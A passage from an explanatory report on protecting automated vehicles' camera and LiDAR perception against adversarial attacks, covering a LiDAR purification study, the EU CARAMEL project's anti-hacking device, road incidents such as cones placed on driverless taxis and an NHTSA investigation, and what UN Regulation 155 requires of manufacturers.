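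In *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025) ran a related purifier for LiDAR on a demonstration vehicle with a Jetson Orin computer. Like LightPure, it turns a fixed number of optimisation rounds into a small neural network. It has about 50,000 parameters, compared with four million in the segmentation model it protects. The researchers describe it as suitable for real-time use but give no frame rate.

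On two public datasets, the purifier restored 57% to 74% of the IoU lost to the attack. On data from the vehicle's 20-minute city drive, it restored only 11% to 18%, even though the attacks were weaker. The researchers did not use the purified data to steer the vehicle, and because the drive data had no labels, they used the segmentation model's own output on clean data as the reference. The model was more vulnerable because they had not retrained it for the vehicle's 16-beam LiDAR.

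### CARAMEL's anti-hacking device

CARAMEL's anti-hacking device was still a plan in 2020. Kyrkou and colleagues wanted it to be fast and light, with low delay and low power consumption. They also wanted it to be functionally safe, meaning that a fault in the device should not endanger the car.

The project produced such a device as part of the onboard control unit, according to CORDIS's *Making smart vehicles more cybersecure*, an article from the EU's research-results service. The partners tested three of the project's four areas of work at Panasonic's premises, including detection of threats to cameras and LiDAR. DATE's *Artificial Intelligence based cybersecurity for connected and automated vehicles*, a project profile on a conference website, describes the device as tamper-proof and says CARAMEL was the first project to implement and demonstrate the concept.

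A demonstration at a company site can show that the components work together, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the device would detect camera attacks or raise false alarms in traffic. The CORDIS list of project outputs includes a roadmap for turning CARAMEL's results into marketable products, so the device was still some way from use in production cars. GuardAI, which involves several of the same researchers, runs until September 2027, and its planned applications include secure perception for connected vehicles.

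### Deliberate attacks and accidental failures on the road

People have deliberately interfered with automated cars on public roads, using much simpler means than adversarial perturbations. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A cone there can affect LiDAR as well as cameras, so these incidents are not clear examples of camera attacks.

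In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving software after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation concerned how the software handled poor visibility, not deliberate attacks.

After a crash, investigators would need the original camera frames and records from several vehicles to distinguish an attack from an accident. Glare that many cars record at one spot probably comes from the roadside, while glare that one car records everywhere more likely comes from its own lens or camera. Neither pattern proves intent, because low sun can cause glare in every car's camera at the same bend and a stone can scratch a lens.

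### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicle types in the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. Manufacturers must have a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and protect against them. Before approval, they must test the protections enough to verify that they work. They must also monitor attacks on their vehicles and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

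Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats and countermeasures. PRISSMA, a French research project on automated mobility, used it to identify cyber threats. The list covers manipulation of the data a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet placed near a gearbox sensor.

The regulation therefore requires security testing but does not specify standard camera attacks, a minimum accuracy under attack or a closed-loop driving test. A manufacturer that identifies camera attacks as a relevant risk must test its protection against them. It can propose its own methods, and the approval authority decides whether the evidence is sufficient.
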